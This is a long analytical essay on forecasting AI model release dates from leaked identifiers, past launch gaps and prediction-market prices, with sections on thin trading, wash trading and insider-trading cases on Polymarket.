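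Press reports based on unnamed staff can give a date weeks ahead, because employees may know the schedule before anything reaches a partner's servers. A report can also describe the plan accurately and still give the wrong date, because the company later changes the plan. In January 2026, people with direct knowledge of DeepSeek's V4 said it would be released in mid-February, but *The February Model Blitz* (Jordamøn, 2026) found no sign of it on the 23rd.

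### The "Claude 5" identifier

Over the weekend of 31 January 2026, a screenshot of what looked like an error log from Google's Vertex AI spread on X. It showed the identifier "claude-sonnet-5@20260203". On Monday 2 February, Polymarket's contract on a release of "Claude 5" by 31 March stood at 86%.

The identifier fitted Anthropic's naming pattern (Opus 4.5 was "claude-opus-4-5@20251101"), but anyone who knew the pattern could have invented it. Marco pointed out in *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Leak* that the only source was a screenshot from somebody who hadn't shown that they had access to the logs. The market price wasn't independent confirmation either, because most traders had presumably seen the same screenshot, although an employee who knew the schedule could also have been buying.

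Intelligibberish's *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Spotted in Vertex AI Logs* (2026) reports that a developer called Ben Taleb Jr. ran a script that asked Google's servers for models by name. The server returned error 404, "not found", for "claude-sonnet-99", a name he had made up. It returned 403, "forbidden", for "claude-sonnet-5" and for Opus 4.6. A 403 normally means that something exists but the user isn't allowed to access it. This was much better evidence than the screenshot because the test included a control and other people could repeat it. It was still weak, because he tried only one made-up name and a server might also return a 403 for a name that somebody has merely reserved.

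Many people took the digits 20260203 for a launch date. On 4 February, *Anthropic “Fennec” leak signals imminent Claude Sonnet 5 launch* (Çıtak, 2026) still described a launch as imminent. The digits did look like a plan, since 3 February was in the future when the screenshot appeared. But while the date in Sonnet 4.5's identifier was its launch date, the date in Opus 4.5's was 23 days before its launch, so 3 February and 26 February were both reasonable guesses.

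Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, but neither counted for Polymarket's *Claude 5 released by…?* contract. The contract required a product named Claude 5, or one recognised as succeeding Claude 4 in the way that Claude 3 succeeded Claude 2, and it excluded anything labelled "Claude 4.5 or similar". Anthropic released no other model before the deadline, so the contract resolved No. *Will Claude 5 be released by March 31, 2026?*, a page that tracked the contract, gives a last price of about 3%, and Orrery's *Will Claude 5 be released by June 30, 2026?* listed it at zero in late April.

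Fable 5, the first model numbered 5, came out on 9 June. The next day Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, showed the contract for 30 June at 100%. Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June, almost five months after the screenshot. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) gives its identifier as "claude-sonnet-5", with no date.

The identifier was good evidence that a release was near, but not of which model it would be. Anthropic did launch a model that week, but the contract paid only on the model's number. Taleb's check did better because one of the two names it found belonged to the model Anthropic launched.

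It's still unclear why the name was wrong. One theory is that Anthropic meant to launch Sonnet 5 that week, failed to deploy it and released Opus 4.6 instead. Traders on Manifold's *Was sonnet 5 meant to be released instead of Opus 4.6?* gave this a 9% chance, though with very little play money behind the price. According to the question's background notes, several organisations with early access announced the model as Opus 4.6 on launch day, which counts against a last-minute swap.

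Another theory is that the rumours described Opus 4.6 under the wrong name. Leakers had attached the code name Fennec to Sonnet 5. In the Claude Code source that leaked two months later, Fennec was an alias for Opus, and some code moved Anthropic employees' settings from Fennec to Opus. That makes it fairly likely that the leakers confused the two models. But such a mix-up doesn't explain why Google's servers treated "claude-sonnet-5" as a real name, so an early Sonnet 5 may have been there too.

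### How often Anthropic releases a model

The simplest alternative to forecasting from leaks is to use the developer's past release dates. The table lists every date from 2025 to 9 November 2026 on which Anthropic launched a model for the public. It relies on Anthropic's release notes from August 2025 onwards, and the last date comes from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. It leaves out the Mythos preview of April 2026, which only selected organisations could use. "Flagship" here means a new model in the highest tier open to the public, which was Opus until Fable 5 replaced it.

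| Launch | Model | Days since last launch | Days since last flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | |
| 22 May 2025 | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 87 | (first counted) |
| 5 Aug 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 75 | 75 |
| 29 Sep 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | |
| 15 Oct 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | 16 | |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 40 | 111 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 73 | 73 |
| 17 Feb 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | |
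| 16 Apr 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 58 | 70 |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 42 | 42 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Fable 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 Jun 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 21 | |
| 24 Jul 2026 | Opus 5 | 24 | |
| 1 Sep 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 39 | 84 |
| 22 Sep 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21 | |
| 28 Sep 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | |
| 7 Oct 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | 9 | |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 33 | 69 |

The 17 gaps between launches add up to 623 days, so the mean gap is about 37 days. To turn this into a probability, suppose that a launch is equally likely on every day. The chance of a launch on a given day is then about 1 in 37, and the chance of none is 36/37. Multiplying 36/37 by itself 30 times gives 0.44, the chance of a month with no launch. The chance of at least one is therefore 56%. The general formula, for a window of t days and a mean gap of g days, is

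P = 1 − exp(−t/g).

Dividing 30 by 37 gives 0.81, the average number of launches in 30 days. The probability of at least one launch is lower than 81% because some months have two or three.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a release.

| What counts as a release | Mean gap (days) | Chance in the next 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Any product update | about 5 | over 99% |
| Any public model | 37 | 56% |
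| A flagship | 67 | 36% |
| A new whole number (Claude 4, Claude 5) | 296 | 10% |

The first row uses Linas's (2026) count of 29 Anthropic product updates between January and May 2026. The last row uses the four gaps between the first Claude, in March 2023, and Fable 5. The February contract was about this rarest kind of event.

Other developers' flagships and smaller models can also follow very different schedules. In early September 2026, Google released its third Flash model (the smaller, faster line) in six weeks, while updates to its larger Pro line seemed to have paused, according to a report quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*. A forecaster would have thought Google was speeding up if they counted every Gemini model, but that it had stalled if they counted only Pro models.

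The estimate also depends on the period used. Anthropic's launches were an average of 55 days apart in 2025, but only 22 days apart between 9 June and 9 November 2026. With an average gap of 22 days, the chance of a new model within 30 days is about 75% instead of 56%. Recent gaps are probably the better guide when a company is speeding up, but there are only seven of them.

The formula also assumes that the time since the last launch makes no difference, which is false for flagships. Only one of the eight flagship gaps was 30 days or shorter, so the record suggests a chance of about 13% in the month after a flagship launch, not the formula's 36%. Six of the gaps lasted at least 60 days, and five of those ended by day 90. A forecaster should therefore go below the formula just after a flagship launch and above it after two months without another. Smaller models are harder to adjust for because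 Anthropic sometimes releases them in bursts, as it did with the three 5.5 models in 15 days.

Over the whole record, the errors mostly cancel out. A public launch followed within 30 days on 63% of the days from 24 February 2025 to 9 November 2026, while the formula gives 56%. For flagships, the figures are 41% and 36%. The formula therefore seems close enough to serve as a baseline, although this isn't an independent test because the mean gaps come from the same dates.

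### What a trace adds

A trace is useful only to the extent that it improves on this baseline. For a fair test of the February identifier, the baseline should use only launch dates known on 2 February 2026. Anthropic's mean gap between launches was then 55 days, so the chance of a launch within a week was about 12%. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so the identifier was useful on this question.

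The screenshot made the forecast worse on the question people were betting on, which was whether Claude 5 would be released by 31 March. The mean gap between whole-number versions was then 267 days, which gives a 19% chance of a release in the 57 days that remained. The market put the chance at 86%. Claude 5 wasn't released by the deadline, so the baseline had a squared error of 0.04 and the market 0.74. One outcome isn't enough to show which method is better, but a trader who knew the baseline would have asked whether a single screenshot justified so large a jump.

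The baseline would also have helped the sceptics. Ten weeks was longer than Anthropic's average gap between releases of any model, and only five days shorter than the 75 days between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Yet Marco doubted a launch on 3 February partly because Opus 4.5 was only ten weeks old, and Intelligibberish called ten weeks an unusually short gap between major models.

In May traders made the opposite mistake, apparently giving new traces almost no weight. Commentary on Polymarket's page mentioned a "Claude 5 Alpha" label and the identifier "claude-jupiter-v1-p" in Anthropic's console, and described a full launch as imminent. (It also gives the wrong date for Opus 4.7, so its other details may be unreliable.) Traders put the chance of a Claude 5 release by 30 June at 18%, barely above the roughly 16% that the formula gave from mid-May. Fable 5 came out on 9 June.

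How much a trace should change a forecast depends on how much more often such traces appear before launches than at other times. Suppose identifiers of unreleased models appear in 60% of the weeks just before a launch and in 6% of other weeks. Finding one then multiplies the odds of a launch by ten, which raises a baseline probability of 12% to 58%. If they appear in 30% of other weeks, finding one only doubles the odds, which raises the probability to 21%.

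As releases become more frequent, a trace adds less to a forecast for the next month. At Anthropic's pace since June 2026, the chance of a new model within 30 days is 75%, even without a trace such as a server log. The chance for a single week is only about 27%, so a trace that points to the right week would still be valuable.

### Leaks that came to nothing

Nobody knows whether the figure for other weeks is closer to 6% or 30%. It can't be estimated from case reports, because people seldom write again about a leak if no product arrives. The "Sonnet 4.8" string is one of the few recorded failures. The precision of these traces is therefore unknown, and the published cases almost certainly overstate it.

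Launches without any leak are just as hard to count, since reporters rarely mention that no leak came before a launch. Lead times are also uncertain, because an identifier becomes news only when somebody finds it, and by then it may have been on the server for weeks. A trace could therefore seem to give only three days' warning because nobody looked sooner.

Anyone could collect better data with little effort. A script like Taleb's could query a fixed list of plausible names every day, along with many made-up names as controls, and record each change in the server's responses. If each change counted as a warning for the next 30 days, a year or two of records would begin to give usable estimates of precision and recall. These estimates would cover only one kind of trace at one cloud provider, and they might not stay accurate. The leaked Claude Code source included an "undercover mode" that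 lets the tool contribute to public software projects without leaving signs of its involvement. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that Anthropic could use this mode to test unannounced models without revealing them.

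## Market prices on release dates

Traders can weigh leaks, past release dates and rumours together, and their bets set a price. But a single price is a poor guide to timing, because it reflects both whether traders expect a release and when they expect it. If an exchange lists the same question with several deadlines, comparing the prices can separate the two.

### How to read a deadline ladder

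A deadline ladder is a set of contracts on the same event with different deadlines. In mid-May 2026, Polymarket's *GPT-5.6 released by...?* listed five deadlines for the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| Deadline | Price | Price divided by the last price |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | under 1% | under 1% |
| 31 May | 14% | 15% |
| 15 June | 77% | 82% |
| 30 June | 89% | 95% |
| 31 July | 94% | 100% |

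The price for the last deadline, the end of July, gives the chance of a release by then, which was 94%. Dividing an earlier deadline's price by this one gives the chance of a release by the earlier deadline, assuming the model is out by the end of July. On that assumption, traders thought there was an 82% chance that GPT-5.6 would be out by 15 June. Subtracting one deadline's price from the next gives the chance of a release between the two, which was 63% for the first half of June and 5% for July.

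A release by 15 June is also a release by 30 June, so prices should never fall as the deadline moves later. They sometimes do, for instance because the last trades in two contracts happened at different times. Isotonic smoothing corrects this by replacing the prices with the closest set of values that never falls. If the 15 June contract stood at 40% and the 30 June contract at 36%, it would set both to 38%. Busy ladders seldom need much correction. In the geopolitical ladders that Fan and colleagues studied, a later deadline was more than two cents cheaper than an earlier one on only 0.6% of the days examined.

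Reading a date that falls between two deadlines takes an assumption. Fan and colleagues assume that an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening on each day between the two. Write S(a) and S(b) for the chances that it still hasn't happened at deadlines a and b. For a day s between them,

S(s) = S(a) × [S(b) / S(a)]^((s − a) / (b − a)).

For 7 June, this gives 0.86 × (0.23/0.86)^(7/15) = 0.46, so the chance of a release by that day was 54%. Using only the 15 June contract, the first to cover 7 June, would have given 77%.

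OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. The market ladder had implied a 94% chance of release by the end of July, but only a 5% chance of release during July. The log score penalty is therefore −log₂(0.05), or 4.32 bits. This is the sum of −log₂(0.94) = 0.09 bits for whether the model would be released by the end of July and −log₂(0.05/0.94) = 4.23 bits for when. A forecaster who accepted the 94% but assumed the same chance of release every day would have given July about 13%, for a timing penalty of roughly 2.9 bits, which is lower than the market's.

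### A test on geopolitical events

Fan and colleagues scored hundreds of ladders, which together give stronger evidence than a single one. They collected all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket from November 2022 to September 2026. From 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts, they identified 208 unscheduled events that happened, such as air strikes, ceasefires and talks. They compared these with 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, whose dates were known in advance. An AI agent searched the web at least twice for the first public report of each geopolitical event, and the researchers dropped any event for which the reported times still differed by more than six hours.

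For each event, the study followed the most heavily traded contract that resolved Yes and counted the event as correctly predicted if the price was at least 0.5. By this measure, the markets correctly predicted all 51 rate decisions a day ahead and 98% a week ahead, compared with 56% and 43% of the unscheduled events. The share for unscheduled events rose to 78% in the last minute, although some of that late rise may reflect earlier reports that the searches missed.

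Prices the day before an event varied widely with the type of event and the contract's deadline. The median was 0.97 for talks, meetings and calls, but only 0.32 for military strikes and for ceasefires. Traders often expected the event but not so soon, so the median was only 0.10 for contracts that expired within a day after it, compared with 0.78 for those that expired at least 90 days after it.

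Market prices can be far off on timing, as they were before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. A week earlier, the contract for a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents and the one for 31 December cost 75. So traders thought a strike was likely that year, but gave only a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) that it would come within the week if it came by 31 December. By the day before the strike, the 28 February contract had fallen to 7 cents. Traders had made the opposite mistake in January, when a contract for a strike by the end of that month reached 78 cents and then expired worthless.

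To measure this across all conflicts, Fan and colleagues grouped 1,551 contracts into 338 ladders. Of these, 282 had enough recent prices to be scored on at least one day, which gave 12,573 daily forecasts. On average, prices carried 0.25 bits more information than the base rate about whether an event would happen, but only 0.04 bits more than a constant daily chance about when it would happen. Timing therefore made up about one eighth of the information in prices. Even that share is uncertain, because the ladders cover just 45 separate conflicts and the error range for the timing part includes zero.

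Almost all of the timing information came from days when prices implied at least a 50% chance of the event. When the chance was below 20%, the dates implied by prices were worse than a forecast that assumed a constant daily chance. Yet traders won and lost more money on timing ($836 million) than on whether events would happen ($662 million). A small group of large accounts took most of the timing profits, but knowing what they had bought didn't improve a forecast made from current prices.

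Fan and colleagues also tested prices as warnings that an event would happen within seven days. The event did happen within seven days for 494 of the 12,573 daily forecasts, or 3.9%. They compared a reading of the whole ladder with the price of the contract with the first deadline at least seven days away. In the table, a warning is any reading of at least 50%.

| Forecast | Brier score | Recall | Precision |
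|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ladder | 0.033 | 18.8% | 44.5% |
| Single contract | 0.062 | 43.5% | 24.1% |
| Always 3.9% | 0.038 | 0% | no warnings |

The last row isn't in the study but follows from its figures, since a constant forecast of the base rate scores 0.039 × 0.961. Measured against it, the whole ladder has a skill of about 13% and the single contract about −64%. Someone who read the single contract as the chance of an event within a week would have done better to ignore the market and say 3.9% every day. (Nobody knew the exact base rate beforehand, but a forecast of zero would have scored only 0.039.)

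The single contract does so badly mostly because people would read its price as the chance of an event within seven days, when its deadline may be weeks away and the price includes the chance of a later event. The price is still informative. For a randomly chosen pair of days, one followed by an event within a week and one not, the price was higher on the first day 85% of the time, compared with 88% for the whole ladder. When each method's warning threshold was set to catch half of the events, their precision was also much closer, at 21% for the single contract and 27% for the ladder.

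### Polymarket's 90% accuracy

Polymarket advertises a much better record. In March 2025 it reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate one month before a market resolved. CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025) attributes the figure to an analysis by data scientist Alex McCullough, which also found 94% accuracy four hours before the event. The analysis counted a market as correct if it priced the eventual outcome above 50%.

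The 90.4% accuracy figure is the share of all prices that were right, which can be high for rare events even when the market misses many of them. Fan and colleagues report that 74% of the Yes/No markets Polymarket had settled by September 2026 resolved No. If the accuracy figure came from a similar mix, then of every 100 markets, 26 would have resolved Yes and 9.6 would have had wrong prices. If all the errors were missed events, the market would have missed 37% of the events while still being 90.4% accurate.

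McCullough acknowledged part of the problem in an interview that CoinDesk cites, explaining that long-range markets look more accurate because many of them concern clearly unlikely outcomes. The analysis also left out extreme prices in markets that had not yet settled but whose outcome was already known. Including them would have made the figure look even better.

Polymarket's prices also seem well calibrated on average. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, sorted trades in resolved markets by price and found that each group's average price was within one cent of its average payout. Shares that cost about 85 cents, for example, paid about 86. A price of 20 cents may well be a fair estimate over thousands of markets, but in the markets where the event happened, that price still indicated that it was unlikely.

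### When the schedule is private

The geopolitical study doesn't cover AI releases, which fall between its two groups of events because their schedules are private.

How easy a planned event is to forecast probably depends on how hard the planners try to keep it secret and how many outsiders they have to tell. The strike on Iran was hard to forecast even though it was planned, because armies hide strikes. AI companies are more like diplomats, who often announce talks in advance, because their cloud partners and early testers have to know about a release. Prices on the day before a release should therefore predict more than 56% of releases, although a company can still surprise traders by releasing a model under an unexpected name.

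The finding about timing is more worrying. Most of the information in geopolitical prices concerned whether an event would happen, and the prices were worst at predicting when. For an AI release, readers usually know already that it will happen and want the market to tell them the date. In May 2026, for example, hardly anybody doubted that OpenAI would eventually release GPT-5.6.

Two considerations support more optimism about market prices on release dates. Prices in the study were more informative about dates once an event looked likely, and model releases usually look likely. Releases are also frequent, so traders get more practice with one developer's habits than with one country's air strikes. Prices from actual release contracts are needed to determine whether these considerations outweigh the reasons for pessimism.

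### The record on AI releases

The table below lists 14 resolved contracts on seven models. A search of news reports, price trackers and saved copies of exchange pages found at least a roughly datable price for each. The contracts are not a random sample or a complete list of what the exchanges offered. The GPT-5 price comes from Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*, and the GPT-5.5 prices come from *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026). The GPT-6 price comes from PolymarketScan's *Will GPT-6 be released by June 30, 2026?*, and the last trades on Gemini 3 come from Struct. For GPT-5.6, the price of the July 8 contract comes from Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by July 8, 2026?*, and the other prices come from Polymarket's ladder in mid-May.

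Numbers in brackets are days before the release if the contract resolved Yes, or days before the deadline if it resolved No. Few prices are available from exactly 30 days before, so the first price column includes prices from two weeks to two months before.

| Contract | Outcome | Two weeks to two months before | About a week before | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 by 10 Aug 2025 | Yes | | 75% (release week) | |
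| Gemini 3 by 31 Aug 2025 | No | | | under 1% |
| Claude 5 by 31 Mar 2026 | No | 86% (57) | | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 by 23 Apr 2026 | Yes | | 64% (7) | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 by 30 Apr 2026 | Yes | | 89% (7) | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 by 22 May 2026 | No | | under 1% (about 6) | |
| GPT-5.6 by 31 May 2026 | No | 14% (about 15) | | |
| GPT-5.6 by 15 Jun 2026 | No | 77% (about 30) | | |
| GPT-5.6 by 30 Jun 2026 | No | 89% (about 45) | | |
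| GPT-6 by 30 Jun 2026 | No | 19% (about 45) | | |
| Claude 5 by 30 Jun 2026 | Yes | 18% (about 25) | | |
| GPT-5.6 by 8 Jul 2026 | No | | 47% (about 10) | |
| GPT-5.6 by 31 Jul 2026 | Yes | 94% (about 54) | | |
| Public Mythos before 1 Aug 2026 (Kalshi) | No | 68% (59) | | |

Only three of the eight early prices were on the right side of 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.41, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. All five prices from about a week before were on the right side, with an average score of 0.09. The four prices from the last day were also on the right side.

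The contrast is probably exaggerated. Three of the five week-ahead prices come from news stories about rising odds, and journalists rarely write about markets with steady odds. In a story published on 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Miller attributes the jump from 64% to 93% to a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

The early failures aren't independent either. Two of the five, the GPT-5.6 contracts for 15 and 30 June, involved the same launch. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI first offered the model only to organisations that the US government had approved, but Polymarket's rule required a release to the general public. Traders may have correctly expected OpenAI to have the model ready in June without anticipating the government's role. Two more failures, the Claude 5 contract for March and Kalshi's Mythos contract, depended on the name of the model that Anthropic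 released.

Traders had also considered a July release unlikely for some time. On 30 April, the contract for release by 30 June stood at 74% in Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?* (2026) and the one for release by 31 July at 79% in Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by July 31, 2026?* (2026). The five-point gap, which implies a 5% chance of a July release, was the same in mid-May. Over those weeks traders became more confident that the model was coming, but they gave no more weight to July, the month in which it was released.

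Counting right and wrong contracts does not distinguish small timing errors from large ones. The contract for 8 July missed the release by one day and paid the same as it would have if OpenAI had cancelled the model.

Contracts on exact dates are a harder test. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and Accrue, which lists prediction markets, reports that $9.3 million of the $13.5 million traded across 18 contracts was on that date. For GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December, it reports $9.2 million out of $10.1 million on the correct date. These totals don't show whether traders knew the dates in advance, because much of the money may have arrived in the last hours, or after the launch, when people were selling nearly certain shares for 99 cents. The last recorded change in the Gemini contract was a rise of 35.4 cents to $1, so it was at around 65 cents not long before.

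In the surviving price records for GPT-5.6, the correct release date was never the favourite. About a week before the launch, the contract in Orrery's *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 9, 2026?* cost 13 cents, roughly what it would be worth if the release were equally likely on each of eight days.

The record fits the geopolitical findings fairly well. Prices from more than two weeks before a release predicted its date poorly, and prices from the final days predicted it much better. But the record covers only seven models, several of them tied to disputes over names or access, so a handful of different outcomes would change this conclusion.

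### The "best AI model" contracts

Every month, traders on both large exchanges also bet on which AI model will be the best, and both exchanges settle the bets using Arena's public text leaderboard. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) explains that Arena's users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores.

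Each of Kalshi's monthly contracts names a model, while each of Polymarket's names a company. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the results for 15 months. In 12 of them, the model that won on Kalshi belonged to the company that won on Polymarket. In the other three, July, September and October 2026, every contract Kalshi had listed settled No, although a company won on Polymarket.

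| Month (2026) | Kalshi's winning model | Kalshi volume | Polymarket's winning company | Polymarket volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | $0.06m | Anthropic | $22.3m |
| July | none of those listed | $1.69m | Anthropic | $8.2m |
| August | Claude Opus 5 (max) | $0.16m | Anthropic | $3.3m |
| September | none of those listed | $0.25m | Anthropic | $4.2m |
| October | none of those listed | $0.10m | Google | $4.2m |

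Anyone who correctly predicted in July that Anthropic would lead, and bought Yes on every Claude model Kalshi listed, lost their whole stake. One likely reason is that new models can reach the top before Kalshi lists a contract on them. Anthropic launched Opus 5 on 24 July, and Kalshi's August question resolved to a version of it. In October, Kalshi had listed only three models.

This also means that adding up Kalshi's prices for the Claude models doesn't give Anthropic's chances. The sum leaves out any Claude model without a contract, including unreleased ones, and that is a large omission in a period when Anthropic launches a model about every three weeks.

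Smaller differences in the rules can matter in a close race. For December 2026, Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. New York time and Polymarket at noon. If models are tied on score, Kalshi breaks the tie by number of votes and then by earlier release, while Polymarket uses the alphabetical order of the companies. A tie between Anthropic and Google would therefore go to Anthropic on Polymarket but could go to either on Kalshi.

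Contracts on the same exchange can also differ in what a price covers. According to Lance!, Kalshi's contract on the best AI at the end of 2026 groups models by family, and on 14 August Claude had a 66.2% chance, ahead of ChatGPT at 14.5%. That price covers any Claude model, while a Claude price in Kalshi's monthly market covers just one.

Prices in these contracts reflect more than the chance of a release. A company's price can rise because traders expect a new model, because an existing model is gaining votes or because a rival has had a setback. On 24 November 2026, Google was priced at 97.25% in that month's contract, mainly because it already had three models near the top of the ranking.

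The two exchanges also resolve disputes over ambiguous wording differently. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a Kalshi staff member judges whether the event satisfies the rule. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026), a study of why similar contracts have different prices on different exchanges, attributes the decision to an Outcome Review Committee. On Polymarket, somebody proposes an outcome, and others have two hours to challenge it. Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA then vote on any dispute, and those on the losing side forfeit some of their stake. This gives voters a reason to guess how others will vote, which may not match the most accurate reading of the rule.

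These disputes can involve large sums. Traders bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its US exchange in 2025, then argued over whether opening it to a small group of testers made it "live", according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). AI developers often launch products this way. Polymarket's Claude Mythos contracts had nearly $3 million in trading when it added its clarification after the launch, Fanpage.it reported. The price before an ambiguous launch therefore partly reflects how traders expect the exchange to interpret its own rule.

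### Thin trading and wash trading

A market price can look precise even when very little money has been traded. In mid-May 2026, Polymarket's *When will GPT-5.6 be released?* offered contracts on separate weeks, plus one on no release by 28 June. Only one contract could pay out, so the prices should have added up to about 100%, but they added up to 204%. Most of the contracts had only $20 of trading, and the one that proved correct, no release by 28 June, was priced at 12%.

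The prices for exact dates were no better. Around 23 June, the prices in Polymarket's *GPT-5.6 released on...?* (2026) for dates up to 15 July added up to about 238%, and many of those contracts had traded just $41. The correct date, 9 July, was priced at 21%, or about 9% if the prices are scaled to add up to 100%. The excess suggests that buyers weren't offering these prices for any serious amount, because if they had been, a trader could have sold every date and locked in a profit.

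A wide gap between bid and ask is often a warning that a market's price is imprecise. Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by June 5, 2026?* shows a price of 52 cents, a gap of 41 cents and $5 of trading in the previous day. If 52 cents was the midpoint, the market was consistent with any probability from about 32% to 73%. Prices in thinly traded markets can also jump without news. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* (2026) shows a contract that fell 14.5 points in a day on $141 of trading, and Struct recorded trades in another GPT-6 contract at 77 and 88 cents within about an hour.

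More trading doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Fan and colleagues found no sign that heavily traded contracts gave earlier warning of events. Qin and Yang found smaller forecast errors in markets with wider gaps between buyers' and sellers' prices, perhaps because specialists dominate those markets. But fewer than 4,000 of the roughly one million markets they compared were about science and technology, so the result may not hold for AI releases, and it isn't a reason to trust a contract with only $20 of trading.

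Total volume is an unreliable measure of how much thought went into a price, partly because it can include wash trades. In these, the same person or a group of cooperating accounts takes both sides of a trade, which raises volume without changing anyone's position. Fan and colleagues flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the markets they studied and removed those trades before reading prices. They also cite an earlier estimate that wash trades made up nearly a quarter of Polymarket's historical volume. In Qin and Yang's data, the median market in every category, including science and technology, had no wash trades, so the practice seems to be concentrated in a minority of markets.

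Polymarket's records also inflate volume because some trades pass through the platform's own routing addresses. Removing those records cut the total in Qin and Yang's archive from $60.9 billion to $28.6 billion. The amount traders are currently offering to buy and sell near a release price is more useful than volume for judging that price. On 8 July, the GPT-5.6 contract stood at 47%, and offers near that price totalled $66.

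## Trading by people with inside knowledge

When a release contract trades this thinly, one employee who knows the launch date could move its price close to the correct value with very little money. Trading on knowledge the public doesn't have is called informed trading, and it becomes insider trading when the trader also breaks a duty to keep that knowledge secret. If informed trading happens often, a sudden rise in a release contract's price could be a better sign of an upcoming release than an entry in a cloud catalogue, because employees see the company's actual schedule.

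### Suspicious bets on OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The Information reported that in the week before, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new language model by 13 December, and that four of them made a total of over $13,000.

Early in 2026, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff that the company had dismissed an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Wired first reported the dismissal in February, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the Wired report at length. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the trades were related to GPT-5.2 or moved any price.

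Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, where traders appear as anonymous "wallets". Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched these records for suspicious bets on OpenAI events since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets. Many concerned release dates, including those of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. One wallet appeared in November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Its owner bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never traded from it again. The largest cluster came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, when 13 wallets with no trading history staked a combined $309,486 on the right outcome.

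Unusual Whales looked at factors including the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. These don't show what the trader knew. A gambler who had seen a public rumour might open a new wallet and bet heavily, and an experienced trader might use a new one so that nobody could copy the bet. It is hard to explain by chance why 13 new wallets made the same large bet within two days, but one person could own them all, and a rumour in a private chat group could produce the same pattern as an employee betting on the launch.

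Judging the criteria would require knowing how many new wallets made similar bets and lost. Suppose traders hold 1,000 positions on OpenAI events, and insiders hold 20 of them. If the criteria flag 16 of those 20 and 5% of the other 980, they flag 65 positions, and about a quarter of these belong to insiders.

Some flags come early enough to serve as warnings. Before the browser launch, the monitoring tool Insider Finder flagged a very large bet on X as possible insider trading. Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* reports that followers copied the trade and made money. According to Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, about 85% of the trades flagged by Polysights, the software suite that includes Insider Finder, won. That figure means little without the prices, since shares bought at 85 cents should win about 85% of the time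 anyway.

### The Google engineer

On 27 May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The office alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million.

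The charges concern search rankings, not AI models. Every December Google publishes Year in Search, a set of lists that includes the people its users searched for most. Prosecutors say that Spagnuolo looked up the results in an internal tool before publication. Lee (2026), in *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info*, quotes some of the bets from the complaint. In one, Spagnuolo allegedly bet about $614,000 that Pope Leo XIV would not be the most-searched person. He paid an average of about 56 cents a share and would have earned roughly $480,000.

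Before the charges, Dubach repeated reports that the same account had earlier made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. Prosecutors have not charged Spagnuolo over those trades, and a correct bet on a launch date doesn't show that he had inside information.

Google put Spagnuolo on leave and called the alleged betting a serious breach of its policies. It also said the tool was available to all employees, according to SAN's *Google employee’s arrest raises questions about insider trading on prediction markets*. If a release date is as widely available within a company, thousands of people could trade on it.

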